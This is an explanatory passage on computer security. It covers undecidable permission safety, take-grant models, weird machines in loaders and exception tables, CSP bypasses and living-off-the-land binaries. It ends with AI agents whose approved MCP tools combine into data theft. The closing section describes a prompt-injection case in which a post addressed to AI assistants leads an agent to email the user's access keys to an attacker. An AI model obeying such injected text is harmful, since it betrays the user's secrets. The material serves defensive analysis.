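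A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not have it. This includes rights that the command immediately deletes, because in a real system someone could read the file before the deletion. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak. An owner can always give rights away, so this test is useful only after we remove trusted users from the table. Before letting Joe read Data, Sam would take himself out of the table and ask whether the remaining users could pass that right to anyone else.

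### Why no procedure can decide every case

The proof uses a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that works on an endless tape of cells with one symbol in each. At every step, the machine reads the symbol in the current cell. Based on that symbol and its internal state, it writes a new symbol, changes its state and moves one cell left or right. No procedure can correctly predict, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

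Harrison and colleagues showed that permission commands can imitate any Turing machine. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Symbols and internal states become rights that a subject has over itself. Suppose the machine is in state *q* at the second cell and reads X, and its rule is to write Y, change to state *p* and move left. The corresponding command checks for *q* and X and then changes the table:

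| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| First cell | W | W, *p* |
| Second cell | X, *q* | Y |
| Third cell | Y | Y |
| Fourth cell | Z, end | Z, end |

The "end" right marks the last cell used so far. If the machine moves past it, another command creates a new subject. At most one command can run at any moment, so users who keep running commands have to carry out the machine's steps in order. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could decide safety for every system could therefore also decide, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, which is impossible.

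Users can run the commands repeatedly, and each command's effect on the table determines which one can run next. The table therefore serves as the counter machine's counters and conditional jump. Because the table's entries are permissions, the computation also changes who has authority.

The theorem means that designers have to examine individual systems or restricted classes of them. Harrison and colleagues warn that it does not imply that every system is unsafe, or that nobody can prove a particular system safe. They identify two restrictions that make safety decidable.

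If each command performs only one step, any possible leak can be reached within a limited number of commands. Deletions never help cause a leak, because no command can check that a right is absent. Creating many objects does not help either, because a one-step command cannot both create an object and give it rights. With *g* kinds of right, *S* subjects and *O* objects, the shortest sequence leading up to a leak has at most *g*(*S* + 1)(*O* + 1) + 1 commands. For four rights, two subjects and four objects, that is 61. But even Sam's command for creating a file takes two steps, one to create it and one to make him its owner. Harrison and colleagues consider systems limited to one-step commands unrealistic.

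Checking such systems can also be slow. When the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected the NP-completeness proof, which had wrongly assumed that rights in these systems are never removed.

The other restriction is to forbid commands that create anything. The table then has a limited number of possible contents, so a reviewer could in principle check them all. Two subjects, four objects and four rights give 32 entries that can each be present or absent, or about 4.3 billion possible tables. Real computers have limited storage, so the question is always decidable for them this way, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

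### The take-grant model

Another way to make safety decidable is to fix the commands in advance. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) studied a system with a small set of fixed rules, now called the take-grant model. They observed that simple protection primitives may interact in very complex ways, and that informal arguments tend to miss possibilities an adversary can use. Lipton and Snyder (1977) developed the method further in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

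The model has two special rights, take and grant. If Ann has the take right over Ben, she can copy any right he has. If Cara has the grant right over Ben, she can give him any right she has. Anyone can also create a new object and receive rights over it, or give up rights of their own.

Suppose Cara can read the payroll file and has the grant right over Ben, while Ann has the take right over Ben. Neither Ann nor Ben can read the file, and Ann has no rights over Cara. Two moves are enough to change that:

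| Move | Who can read the payroll |
|---|---|
| Start | Cara |
| Cara grants Ben her right to read the file | Cara, Ben |
| Ann takes that right from Ben | Cara, Ben, Ann |

Rights can also pass from the holder of a take right to the person it covers. Suppose instead that only Ann can read the payroll, and that her take right over Ben is the only connection between them. Ben can create a folder and receive take and grant rights over it. Ann takes the grant right over the folder from Ben and uses it to give the folder her right to read the payroll. Ben then takes that right from the folder. A reviewer who checked only what Ann could take from Ben would have missed this.

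Because such detours always exist, the test for safety is simple. When all the parties can act, one party can obtain a right if another already has it and a chain of take and grant rights connects the two, whatever the direction of each link. A computer can check this by following the connections outwards from one party, in time proportional to the size of the system. It does not have to try sequences of moves, even though the parties may create any number of new objects.

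The test considers the worst case, in which everyone along the chain cooperates. Cara might refuse to grant anything, and then Ann would not get the right. The test's speed also depends on the rules being fixed, so a designer cannot add a condition such as a manager's approval before a grant. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes how later researchers, including Sandhu, built models to find out which features make safety undecidable. A long list of commands can therefore be easy to check, and a short one impossible for any general procedure to check, depending on what the commands can change.

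These results cover rights, not the information they protect. If Cara reads the payroll and types the figures into a message to Ann, Ann gains no rights, so a check for leaked rights would find nothing wrong. Researchers later extended the take-grant model with rules for information flow to cover such cases.

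## Configuration and metadata that compute without any fault

The permission commands in Harrison and colleagues' proof can imitate a computer without any fault, but the proof concerns an abstract system. Researchers have also built computers from real processors, file formats and settings, using only valid input. *Computing with BGP*, a 2012 paper by Chiesa and colleagues listed at *What are Weird Machines?*, builds Turing machines from the configuration of the protocol that routes traffic between networks. Such cases do not fit Dullien's definition of a weird machine neatly, because they need no fault to start. They are closer to an agent whose tools all work correctly, so it matters whether their builders gained any authority as well as the ability to compute.

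### A program made almost entirely of copies

Dolan's *mov is Turing-complete* (2013) showed that an x86 program needs hardly any instruction except `mov`, which copies a value. `mov` can put a constant in a register, load a register from memory or store a register in memory, but it cannot compare two values or jump to another part of the program.

Dolan compares two values by using them as addresses. One register holds the address *x* and another holds *y*. The program writes 0 at *x*, writes 1 at *y*, and then reads *x*. The result is 1 if *x* equals *y*, because the second write replaces the first, and 0 otherwise.

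| Step | *x* = 200, *y* = 300 | *x* = 200, *y* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 0 at *x* | Address 200 holds 0 | Address 200 holds 0 |
| Write 1 at *y* | Address 300 holds 1 | Address 200 holds 1 |
| Read *x* | 0 | 1 |

The program can use this answer to choose between two values. It stores one at address 400 and the other at 401, then reads from address 400 plus the answer. An answer of 0 selects the first value, and 1 selects the second. The `mov` instruction can do this addition itself while working out the address.

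The JBIG2 commands in the iMessage exploit could also select between values, but the decoder ran them only once. Dolan's program has to repeat, so he adds one unconditional jump from the end of the list of `mov` instructions back to the start. Each pass tests one rule of a Turing machine. Every instruction runs whether or not the rule applies, but if it doesn't, the program selects the old values and leaves the simulated machine unchanged. To stop, the program selects the invalid address 0 and tries to read it, which ends the run.

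This program can compute without comparisons or conditional jumps because a stored value determines which address the next instruction uses. Dullien suspected that this kind of indirection makes programs hard to protect.

Dolan's construction gives nobody new authority. He leaves out input and output, and someone who can run a list of `mov` instructions on an ordinary computer can usually run any other instructions too. Its practical use has been concealment. *The M/o/Vfuscator* (Domas, 2015) rewrites whole programs as `mov` instructions to make them hard to reverse engineer. An analyst usually follows a program by its comparisons and jumps, and the rewritten version has almost none.

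### Programs for the loader

A Linux program file contains metadata as well as machine code. Before the program starts, a loader brings the required libraries into memory and fills in addresses that could not be determined at compile time. The metadata includes relocation entries, which each specify a location to change and how to change it, and symbols, which record the names and values of things such as functions.

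In 2013 Shapiro, Bratus and Smith, in *“Weird Machines” in ELF*, presented Cobbler, a tool that compiles programs into this metadata. (ELF is the file format.) The relocation entries serve as instructions and the symbols as registers. The specification for 64-bit x86 systems defines 37 types of relocation entry, and Cobbler uses three:

| Type of entry | What the loader does | Use in Cobbler |
|---|---|---|
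| RELATIVE | Writes a number from the entry to a chosen address | Sets a constant |
| COPY | Copies bytes from the address in a symbol to a chosen address | Moves a value |
| SYM | Adds a number from the entry to a symbol's value and writes the sum to a chosen address | Adds |

If a symbol's value is 2 and a SYM entry contains the number 3, the loader writes their sum, 5, to a chosen address. That address can be inside another symbol, so a later entry can use the result, or inside a later entry, so the program can change its own instructions.

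The loader has no instruction for jumping to a different entry, so Cobbler creates one by changing the loader's records. The loader goes through a list of loaded files and processes each file's table of entries until it reaches a stored end address. Cobbler's entries make the list point from the file back to itself and change the recorded start of its table to the entry where the program should continue. They then set the end address to 0, which ends the current pass. The loader moves to the next file, which is the same file, and starts at the new entry.

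For a conditional jump, the end address that the loader writes depends on the data. One kind of symbol can hold either a value or the address of a function that returns the value, depending on one of the symbol's fields. Cobbler copies the number being tested into that field. If the number is zero, the loader writes the symbol's own value, a high address, and continues to the next entry. Otherwise, the loader calls the function, which returns 0, and writes that as the end address, so the jump takes place.

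With these operations, Cobbler can compile Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny Turing-complete language, except for its input and output instructions. Every entry is well-formed, and the loader processes each one according to its type, so checking the entries one at a time would find nothing wrong. Still, Shapiro and colleagues doubt that the loader's developers expected it to perform general computation.

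### A backdoor in nine entries

Shapiro and colleagues also used the loader to plant a backdoor in `ping`, a program that tests whether another computer responds. Their version of `ping` started with the rights of root, the all-powerful administrator account, and gave them up early in its run. They added nine relocation entries and one symbol, which made two of the program's calls go to different library functions:

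| What `ping` tried to do | What it did with the new entries |
|---|---|
| Give up root's rights | Looked up the user's identity, which changed nothing |
| Compare the text after the option `--type` with a known word | Ran the program named after `--type` |

Anyone who used the option could now run any program as root. Without the option, `ping` worked normally. The entries had to find the C library in memory, calculate the addresses of two functions and store them, which takes only copying and addition. Shapiro and colleagues point out that the backdoor did not need the loader's full computing power.

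The backdoor gave new authority to the users of the altered file. Whoever planted it already needed permission to change `ping`, which only root has on a normal system. A supplier who ships an altered copy doesn't need the metadata either, because they could put a backdoor in the machine code. In both cases, putting the backdoor in the metadata hides it from a reviewer who inspects only the machine code, because that code is unchanged.

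Some automatic checks have had the same gap. Shapiro and colleagues describe `signelf`, a tool that signs certain sections of a program file but not the metadata that specifies where those sections are. They also describe a Windows technique by a researcher known as Skape, in which relocation entries rewrite a program's code as it loads, so the code that runs looks nothing like the code in the file.

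An even smaller change, which computes nothing, could have a similar effect on a Mac. Apple's program format stores the names of library functions among its loading instructions. Suppose a program calls `setuid` to give up administrator rights. If someone changes one letter to make the name `getuid`, the program will look up the user's identity instead and keep its rights.

An attacker gains more from the loader if the program also has a memory fault. *How the ELF Ruined Christmas* (Di Federico, Cama and colleagues, 2015) presents Leakless, a tool for this situation. Programs often look up a library function only when they first call it. The program passes the loader the number of a relocation entry, and the loader follows the entry to a name, finds the function with that name and calls it. Leakless makes the loader do this for a function the attacker chooses. Because the loader finds the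 address, the attacker can defeat address randomisation without a leaked address.

The attacker can choose a function that the program never uses, as long as the function's library is in memory, and does not need a Turing-complete set of gadgets. Di Federico and colleagues surveyed several Linux distributions and FreeBSD, and found that the vast majority of programs in the default installations would be open to the technique if they had a suitable fault. Here the attacker does gain the authority to do whatever the program is allowed to do. The attacker gets in through the memory fault, then uses the loader's normal service to call any available function.

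### Exception tables

Two years before Cobbler, Oakley and Bratus had found a more convenient way to compute, with the tables that C++ programs use to recover from errors. When a program throws an exception to signal an error, a support library works back through the functions that led to that point until it finds one that can handle it. At each step, the library must restore the processor's registers to the values they had in the earlier function, so it follows rules that the compiler stored in the program file.

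A full table of rules would be larger than the program's own code, so the file contains compact instructions for producing the parts that the library needs. The format, DWARF, has to suit many kinds of processor, and its designers allowed a rule to be a small program that calculates a register's value. These programs can do arithmetic, read memory and branch on a result. Oakley and Bratus, in *Exploiting the hard-working DWARF* (2011), conclude that such programs are Turing-complete. In the version they studied, a rule had only 64 words of working space, which they found enough for interesting programs.

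"Exploiting the Hard-Working DWARF" describes a test program that read a line of text and printed a canned reply, or threw an exception if the text was unexpected. Changing only the program's exception tables made unexpected input open a shell instead. A rule of fewer than 200 bytes in those tables could search memory for the C library and find the function needed to start other programs, which the test program had never used.

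The rules cannot write to memory directly, so Oakley and Bratus had to pass the calculated address to the rest of the program another way. The support library places restored values on the stack before copying them into registers, and a rule can set the stack pointer. They pointed it at the calculated address and made the program resume at a return instruction, so the processor jumped into the library, as in a return-into-libc attack. The attack could use the address because the tables control where the program resumes, and it ran with the rights the program already had.

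Oakley and Bratus stress that their method "does not rely on bugs", but someone must still change the program file, or use a separate memory fault to change the tables while the program runs. As with `ping`, a person who can change the file could also change its code. The main benefit of changing the tables instead is that fewer people look at them. In a small test, the antivirus program F-Prot detected known malware in a program's code section but missed the same bytes in the exception tables. Oakley and Bratus treat this as circumstantial evidence because they could not inspect how commercial antivirus products work.

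### A computer that completes no instructions

A 32-bit x86 processor also reads tables that the kernel sets up. They specify which addresses are in use and how to respond to a page fault, which occurs when a program accesses an address that is not in use. One possible response is to switch tasks, which means the processor saves its registers to memory and loads another set.

In *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* (2013), Bangert, Bratus and colleagues made every response to a page fault begin at another missing address. The processor faults again before it completes an instruction, switches to the next task, faults there too, and continues indefinitely.

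Each fault can also do a small calculation, because the processor tries to push an error code onto the stack, which lowers the stack pointer by four. *Instruction-less computation* (2015) gives a simplified description in which the stack pointer holds four times a variable's value, so a fault subtracts one from the variable. If the variable is already zero, the processor has no valid place to write the error code. This causes a double fault, for which the tables specify a different task.

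| Value before the fault | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The processor saves 1 | The task for a page fault |
| 1 | The processor saves 0 | The task for a page fault |
| 0 | The value stays at 0 | The task for a double fault |

The faults therefore combine two of the counter machine's instructions, subtracting one and jumping on zero. The processor can store the result in a different variable from the one it read, so the same step can also copy a value. Bangert and colleagues proved this single instruction Turing-complete by using it to imitate another one-instruction computer. They then used it to run Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its neighbours. Each cell took 31 of these instructions per round, and ordinary code displayed the results.

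The processor's designers tried to prevent tasks from interrupting one another in a loop. The processor marks a task as busy when entering it and is not supposed to enter a task that is already marked. But the mark is in ordinary memory, and Bangert and colleagues arranged the tables so that the processor erased it while saving its registers. The Linux loader has a similar check against processing a file's entries twice, which Cobbler bypasses by making the loader reset its record. Both checks relied on records that the computation could change, much as O'Hara could edit the list that was supposed to keep him out of a file.

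Normally only the kernel can set up these processor tables, so Bangert and colleagues wrote their own small kernel. They call the machine neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. Anyone able to build it already controls the computer and gains no authority from it. The machine could still hide a program from an analyst who records the instructions a processor completes, because the computation would not appear in the record. *Computing with traps*, the project's code page, describes this kind of concealment as a practical use.

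Later researchers moved the computation into the processor's timing. *Computing with Time* (Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine that stores a bit according to whether a piece of data is in the processor's fast cache, and performs logic through instructions that the processor starts early and then cancels. The machine took about 26 minutes to calculate one standard cryptographic hash, and the researchers used the method to hide malware that was already on a computer. *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2024) describes using such a machine to decrypt a hidden program. A 2026 talk, *Transient Architectural Execution*, still described existing machines of this kind as very limited.

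### Full computation with four system calls

Linux's seccomp strict mode also limits a program's authority without limiting what it can compute. The program may make only four system calls, which let it read from a file or connection that is already open, write to one, exit, and return to its normal work after handling a signal (an interruption delivered by the kernel). If it makes any other system call, the kernel kills it. The program cannot switch the mode off.

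The mode dates from 2005 and was originally meant to let people safely run strangers' calculations on their computers. A program running in this mode has the processor's usual arithmetic, comparisons and jumps, so it is as Turing-complete as any other. It cannot open another file, start a program or make a new network connection, because each of these takes a forbidden call. Asking the kernel for more memory would also end the run.

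The restriction also limits an attacker who takes over the program through a memory fault. Return-oriented programming would still let the attacker compute anything. But the system call that starts a shell would kill the program, and so would the call McDonald used to make injected code executable. The attacker could make only the four permitted calls, unless a fault in the kernel or the processor offered a way around the restriction.

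How much those calls can do depends on what is open when the mode begins. If the program has one connection for receiving a problem and another for returning the answer, the attacker can send back a wrong answer or any data the program holds. If the second connection leads to something like the finance department in the "Payment approved" example, write permission may be enough to cause serious harm. The kernel enforces the list of calls, but whoever sets up the program has to choose the connections.

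Strict mode works because the kernel checks requests instead of trying to recognise dangerous calculations, and none of the four permitted calls can add a fifth or open another connection. A reviewer can therefore examine those calls and the connections they use instead of every program someone might run. This nearly meets the strict condition for harmless tools, although the reviewer still has to consider what the recipient does with the data.

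Strict mode and the `ping` backdoor are examples from real software that support Dullien's view that Turing-completeness is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm. Shapiro and colleagues also call it a mistake to treat a Turing-complete attack as more dangerous in practice than a simpler one that opens a root shell. In *Page Fault Liberation Army*, Bratus and Bangert (2013) likewise wished for a finer scale for measuring the power of exploits. A reviewer of a tool list would learn more by checking what each call can reach and whether one call can extend the reach of the next.

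## Allowlists of trusted scripts and programs

Seccomp strict mode permits four system calls, few enough for one person to check. A website or an office computer needs a much longer allowlist, made up of whole scripts and programs that can change accounts, send data and delete files. These scripts and programs resemble an agent's tools more closely than code fragments or drawing commands do, because each one already has effects that matter to someone.

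### How a website lists its trusted scripts

A web page can contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. A script on a bank's page can read the balance and submit a payment because it acts with the visitor's login. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker uses a flaw in the site to insert their own script into the page. For example, if a forum displays comments without removing or escaping any code in them, someone can post a script as a comment and every reader's browser will run it.

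Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second line of defence in case a site has such a fault. Along with the page, the site sends the browser a policy that lists the sources from which scripts may come, such as the site's own server and a company that provides maps. The browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. It also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, unless the policy contains the keyword `unsafe-inline`. An attacker who can add text to the page therefore needs a listed source that will supply a harmful script.

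### Trusted servers that run what they are given

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) describes several ordinary website features that meet this need. The most common is the callback. Suppose a page gets the temperature from another company's server by loading the answer as a script. The page's request names the function to call with the answer, say `showWeather`, and the server replies with a one-line script, `showWeather(12)`. The server uses whatever name it receives. An attacker can inject a request to the same server that names `closeAccount`, and the browser will run `closeAccount(12)` because the script came from an approved source.

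Some servers accept only text that looks like a function's name, which limits the attacker to functions the page already has. Others accept any text, so the attacker can send a whole program as the "name" and get it back as an approved script. In the study's data, 39 percent of the callback addresses that defeated a policy accepted any text.

A listed server can also be dangerous because of a library it hosts. AngularJS, a popular library for building web pages, evaluates expressions that appear between double curly brackets in the page's text. An attacker can inject a request for the library and then an expression for it to evaluate. This works even if the attacked site doesn't use AngularJS, as long as one of its approved servers has a copy. Even a data file or an error message can serve as a script if it repeats text that the attacker chose, because browsers are lenient about file types.

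None of these features is a security fault for the company whose server has it. The weather company has no reason to remove its callback. Whether the callback is harmless depends on which other sites have put the server on their lists, and the company may not know which sites those are.

### The survey of 26,011 policies

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google took their data from one of the company's search indexes, which covered about 106 billion pages on a billion hostnames, crawled within about 20 days. About 1.6 million hostnames had a policy, but a million of those belonged to five e-commerce systems that used the same few policies. Removing duplicates left 26,011 policies.

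The researchers automatically tested each policy for four weaknesses: allowing inline scripts, allowing scripts from any host, lacking a rule for plug-ins such as Flash (which could also run scripts), and listing a host with unsafe content. To find such hosts, they collected web addresses containing a setting with a name like "callback", requested each one again with a changed value, and checked whether the reply began with that value. They found callbacks on 194,908 domains and copies of AngularJS on 101,330.

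| Policies | Number | Allow inline scripts | List an unsafe host | Bypassable in at least one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 84.38% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and meant to control scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict | 2,437 | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The often-quoted failure rate of about 95 percent for allowlists combines two problems. Most of the policies allowed inline scripts, so an attacker could ignore the list of sources. The strict policies are a better test because none of them allowed inline scripts or scripts from every host. Some strict policies failed only through Flash, which browsers have since dropped, but callbacks alone defeated 968 of the strict policies, or about 40 percent. The researchers could search only for patterns they already knew, so they may have missed others.

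Longer lists were less safe. The researchers describe very short lists as "still quite safe", but they could bypass 94.8 percent of policies that listed 12 hosts, the median number. Fixing the hosts most useful to an attacker would not have helped much. The top ten were enough to bypass 68 percent of all policies, but if those ten had removed their callbacks and copies of AngularJS, the remaining hosts would still have been enough to bypass 66 percent.

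Google had the same difficulty with Google Maps Activities. It gave the product a list-based policy in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year as the product and its suppliers changed. The list grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which contained a callback that undid the protection. Entries can also become unsafe without anyone editing them. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 prominent domains. They found that attackers could get past lists that looked secure by registering listed domains that had expired or that the site's owner had mistyped.

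### Two narrow entries that admit a third script

A site can narrow an allowlist entry from a whole server to a single file, which should exclude callbacks elsewhere on that server. Suppose a policy allows everything on shop.example but only the file `map.js` on partner.example. The shop's server also has a redirector, an address that forwards the browser to any location the request specifies. Sites commonly use redirectors for logins.

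The attacker injects a script whose address is the redirector, which sends the browser to some other file on partner.example. The browser approves the first address because it is on shop.example. After the redirect, it checks that partner.example is on the list but no longer checks which file it is loading, so the script runs. CSP's designers relaxed this check on purpose because of a privacy concern about how browsers handle redirects between sites.

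Together, the two entries allow every file on the partner's server, although the site's owner had approved only `map.js`. The attacker needs both, because the partner's entry alone allows only `map.js`, and the redirector cannot lead to a script on the partner's server unless the partner has an entry.

### Approving scripts with one-time tokens

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can keep such a list secure for a complex site, and recommended approving individual scripts instead. The server generates a nonce, a random single-use token, and puts it in the policy and on each script the developer wrote into the page. The browser runs only scripts with the right token. An attacker can still inject a request to the weather company's callback, but the browser won't run the reply because the attacker can't guess the token.

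Tokens are hard to use in practice because scripts often load other scripts, and older libraries don't pass the token on. The researchers therefore proposed the keyword `strict-dynamic`, which extends approval to any script that an approved script adds in the normal way. It also makes the browser ignore the list of hosts. Google Maps Activities switched to this kind of policy and, by the time of the paper, had not needed to change it since.

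A site can combine both kinds of control by sending two policies. The browser then runs only scripts that satisfy both, so a security team can set the permitted hosts while developers approve individual scripts.

A token does not restrict the data that a script uses. If a fault lets an attacker insert text inside an approved script, the browser will run that text too. Under `strict-dynamic`, an attacker who can change the address from which an approved script loads another script can make the browser run their code. The token must also be new each time the page loads, because if a cache repeatedly serves a page with the same token, an attacker can read the token and copy it.

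### Script gadgets

The more general way to bypass tokens is to use approved scripts to carry out the attack. *Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web* (Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues, 2017) calls the pieces of those scripts that are useful to an attacker "script gadgets" and compares the method to return-into-libc.

Suppose a page has an approved script that finds every button, reads a label stored with it, and inserts the label into the page as formatted text. An attacker who can inject text adds a button whose label is an encoded script. The button contains nothing that the browser would run, so the policy does not block it. The approved script then inserts the label in a form that does run. Lekies and colleagues searched 16 popular libraries by hand for gadgets that could defeat different policies, and found that whether a policy stops this last step depends on how it extends trust.

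| Type of policy | Libraries with a gadget that defeats it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| List of hosts with no known unsafe content | 3 |
| Token on every script | 4 |
| Policy that lets scripts run text as code | 10 |
| Token with `strict-dynamic` | 13 |

The plain token was much harder to defeat than the version with `strict-dynamic`. (Two of the 13 libraries also needed a policy that lets scripts run text as code.) `strict-dynamic` made the policy easier to adopt by giving every approved script the added authority to approve others, much as a subject in the take-grant model can hand on its rights. Many libraries have a function that builds new page elements from text, and if a gadget makes this function build a script, the new script is approved too.

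One gadget that defeated plain tokens was in a library called Ractive. Its expressions can read properties of the page, including the token on the currently running script. The attack copies that token onto a new script, which the browser then accepts. Lekies and colleagues report that all the expression languages they investigated are Turing-complete, but this attack needs no loop or arithmetic, only a way to copy one value that carries authority from a place the attacker can read to a place the attacker controls.

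Another attack shows how two harmless steps can get past a filter that examines them separately. A page's address can contain a script, so the browser add-on NoScript blocks injected text that would set the address to a value the attacker chose. The attackers used the library Knockout to split setting the address into two expressions. The first gives the page's address another name, and the second changes whatever has that name. NoScript recognised neither expression as an attack.

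To find out how common gadgets are, Lekies and colleagues visited 647,085 pages from 4,557 of the web's most popular domains. Their modified browser recorded each time a script passed text from the page to a function that might run it. From these records they generated about 1.8 million test attacks. Of these, 285,894 worked, on 906 domains, or 19.88 percent of those visited.

That figure is a lower bound on the share of sites with gadgets, since the browser did not log in or click on anything. It does not measure how many sites have policies that fail, because the researchers simulated the initial fault in each page and did not adapt their attacks to particular policies. They doubt that removing gadgets is practical, because some are features that developers want and others are unintended paths through the code. In Polymer, for example, an expression could change a private setting that Polymer's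 developers never meant expressions to reach.

### Adoption and evidence of benefit

Ten years after the first study, most sites still have no policy, and most existing policies don't use tokens. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, reports that 21.9 percent of sites had a policy, up from 18.5 percent a year earlier. Most of these sites used the policy for purposes other than restricting scripts, such as requiring encrypted connections. Among policies with a rule for scripts, 92 percent contained `unsafe-inline`, about 20 percent used tokens and about 10 percent used `strict-dynamic`.

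A crawl on 13 June 2026 found policies on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites, according to *10 years of watching the web* by Report URI, which sells tools for monitoring these policies. Tokens appeared on 41,936 sites, about 5 percent of all the sites that responded. The crawl found `unsafe-inline` in only 46.8 percent of policies, but it counted every policy, including those with no rule for scripts, so its percentages are not comparable with HTTP Archive's. The keyword also weakens fewer policies than either count suggests, because browsers ignore it in some, including those that combine a token with `strict-dynamic`.

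Progress has been slow partly because of the code already on many pages. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites an earlier study by Steffens and colleagues of how third-party content complicates such policies. Steffens and colleagues found that 86 percent of sites had to allow inline scripts, because JavaScript code adds inline instructions to their pages. Such a site must rewrite its code, or get its suppliers to rewrite theirs, before it can enforce a strict policy.

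The studies also contain evidence that a careful policy stops attacks. The 2016 tests revealed no way past 49 percent of the strict policies, and Lekies and colleagues found no gadget that defeated a plain token in 12 of their 16 libraries. A more thorough search might have found something, but an attacker would have to repeat it for each site.

Google's own experience is more direct but limited evidence. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* says that XSS accounted for 30 percent of Google's payments to outside researchers who reported faults in 2018 and 4.1 percent in 2023, and credits the drop to Google's move to CSP. The share would also have fallen if Google had paid more for other kinds of fault, and other protections may have contributed. Still, the large drop fits the prediction of Weichselbaum and colleagues, who had examined hundreds of XSS faults inside Google and expected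 tokens to block most of them.

### Approved programs on a computer

Application allowlisting applies the same idea to the programs on a computer. The operating system starts a program only if it matches a rule, which may specify the exact file, its location or the company that signed it. A harmful program that arrives by email matches no rule and does not start, even if the user opens it.

Approving everything that Microsoft has signed is convenient, because Windows needs those programs to work, but it has the same drawback as approving a whole server. Attackers can "live off the land" by using the programs that are already there. *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* (LOLBAS) is a public catalogue of such programs for Windows. Each entry must be a file signed by Microsoft and must usually have some "unexpected" function useful to an attacker, such as running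 code, stealing passwords or hiding data. GTFOBins is a similar catalogue for Unix systems, and together they have hundreds of entries.

When an approved program starts a second program, the operating system normally checks the second one against the allowlist too. These programs avoid that check because they can run code from a file themselves, so the operating system detects only a permitted program opening some data. SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of tools in Microsoft's .NET Framework that can compile code on the spot. The code that such a tool compiles may look like a document to an allowlist, just as the stack words in return-oriented programming looked like text.

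Unix administrators use another kind of allowlist, in a program called `sudo`, to let staff run certain commands with full administrator rights without giving them the administrator's password. A utility that can start another program is more dangerous here, because `sudo` checks only the first program, and the second normally inherits the first one's rights.

Suppose a support team needs to record network traffic, which requires administrator rights. The administrator approves the recording tool and leaves its options unrestricted, because the team has to choose what to record. One option names a program to compress each finished recording. The tool does not check that this program compresses anything, so a team member can name any program and it will run with full rights. The rule therefore gives the team as much authority as a shell would, although an administrator would probably have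 noticed a shell on the list.

A utility can be too broad even if it cannot start other programs. GTFOBins lists the file archiver 7z under file reading because, when run with administrator rights, it can reproduce the contents of files that its user is not allowed to open. A utility that can write any file is worse, because it could change the list of administrators, as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara could change the list of people allowed to open a file.

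Administrators can specify which options are allowed as well as which program. `sudo` supports this, and it can also prevent many programs from starting others, although they can still read or write files themselves. For Windows, Microsoft publishes a list of its own programs that it advises organisations to block unless they need them. Like any blocklist, it will omit programs whose unexpected functions nobody has reported. SANS Internet Storm Center advises recording when these tools run. Its examples include `ping`, which scripts can use as a timer because it sends one request per second, so a record of unusual use will also contain a lot of harmless activity.

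The catalogues show how an attacker who is already inside a computer can get past such an allowlist, but they do not record how many attacks it stops. If the allowlist blocks the attacker's own program, the attacker has to find an approved program that does the same job, and a short list may not contain one.

### Items that were always general, and items that became broad together

The web policies and the program lists failed in two ways that call for different checks.

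| Permitted items | What the reviewer meant to allow | What they also allowed | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather server's callback | Showing the temperature | Calling other functions, or running any script | General all along |
| Traffic recorder with open options | Recording traffic | Running any program as administrator | General all along |
| Redirector and one file on a partner's server | The shop's scripts and one map script | Any script on the partner's server | Broad together |
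| Two Knockout expressions | Naming a value and changing a value | Running a script through the page's address | Broad together |

If an item on the allowlist was general-purpose from the start, a reviewer can discover this by examining that item alone, as long as they consider every input it accepts and not just the usual ones. For example, they could find the traffic recorder's compression option in its manual. An agent's tool may also accept inputs that let it do far more than its label suggests. Removing such an item, or allowing it only fixed inputs, permanently solves that problem.

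Examining items one at a time will miss those that each allow little but allow much more in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The median policy in the 2016 study listed 12 hosts, which form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. The longest listed 512 hosts, which form 130,816 pairs. Removing one member of a dangerous pair may not help, because another item on the list may take its place. The browser could have prevented the redirect attack without removing any items from the list if it had kept checking which file it was loading after the redirect.

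## AI agents whose approved tools combine into harm

A website's scripts mostly run in an order its developers chose, but an agent chooses the order of its tools while it works. Anyone who can influence that choice may be able to use ordinary tools as gadgets. To find such tools, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. They confirmed that 1,062 of the tools (8.7 percent) could be used in a chain that steals private data. These tools came from 370 of the servers (27.2 percent).

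### A theft that takes three ordinary tools

The researchers counted the tools that have each of the three capabilities the chain needs. The counts add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools have more than one capability.

| Capability | Ordinary use | Role in the theft | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads text that outsiders can write | Finding recent posts on a topic | Brings in the attacker's instructions | 487 |
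| Reads private data | Opening a file | Collects the secret | 406 |
| Sends text to others | Sending an email | Delivers the secret | 190 |

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent for the latest posts about a conference. One of the posts contains instructions addressed to AI assistants. The agent reads the post, opens a file that holds the user's access keys, and emails the contents to the attacker. The user gets the posts they asked for and may not notice anything else.

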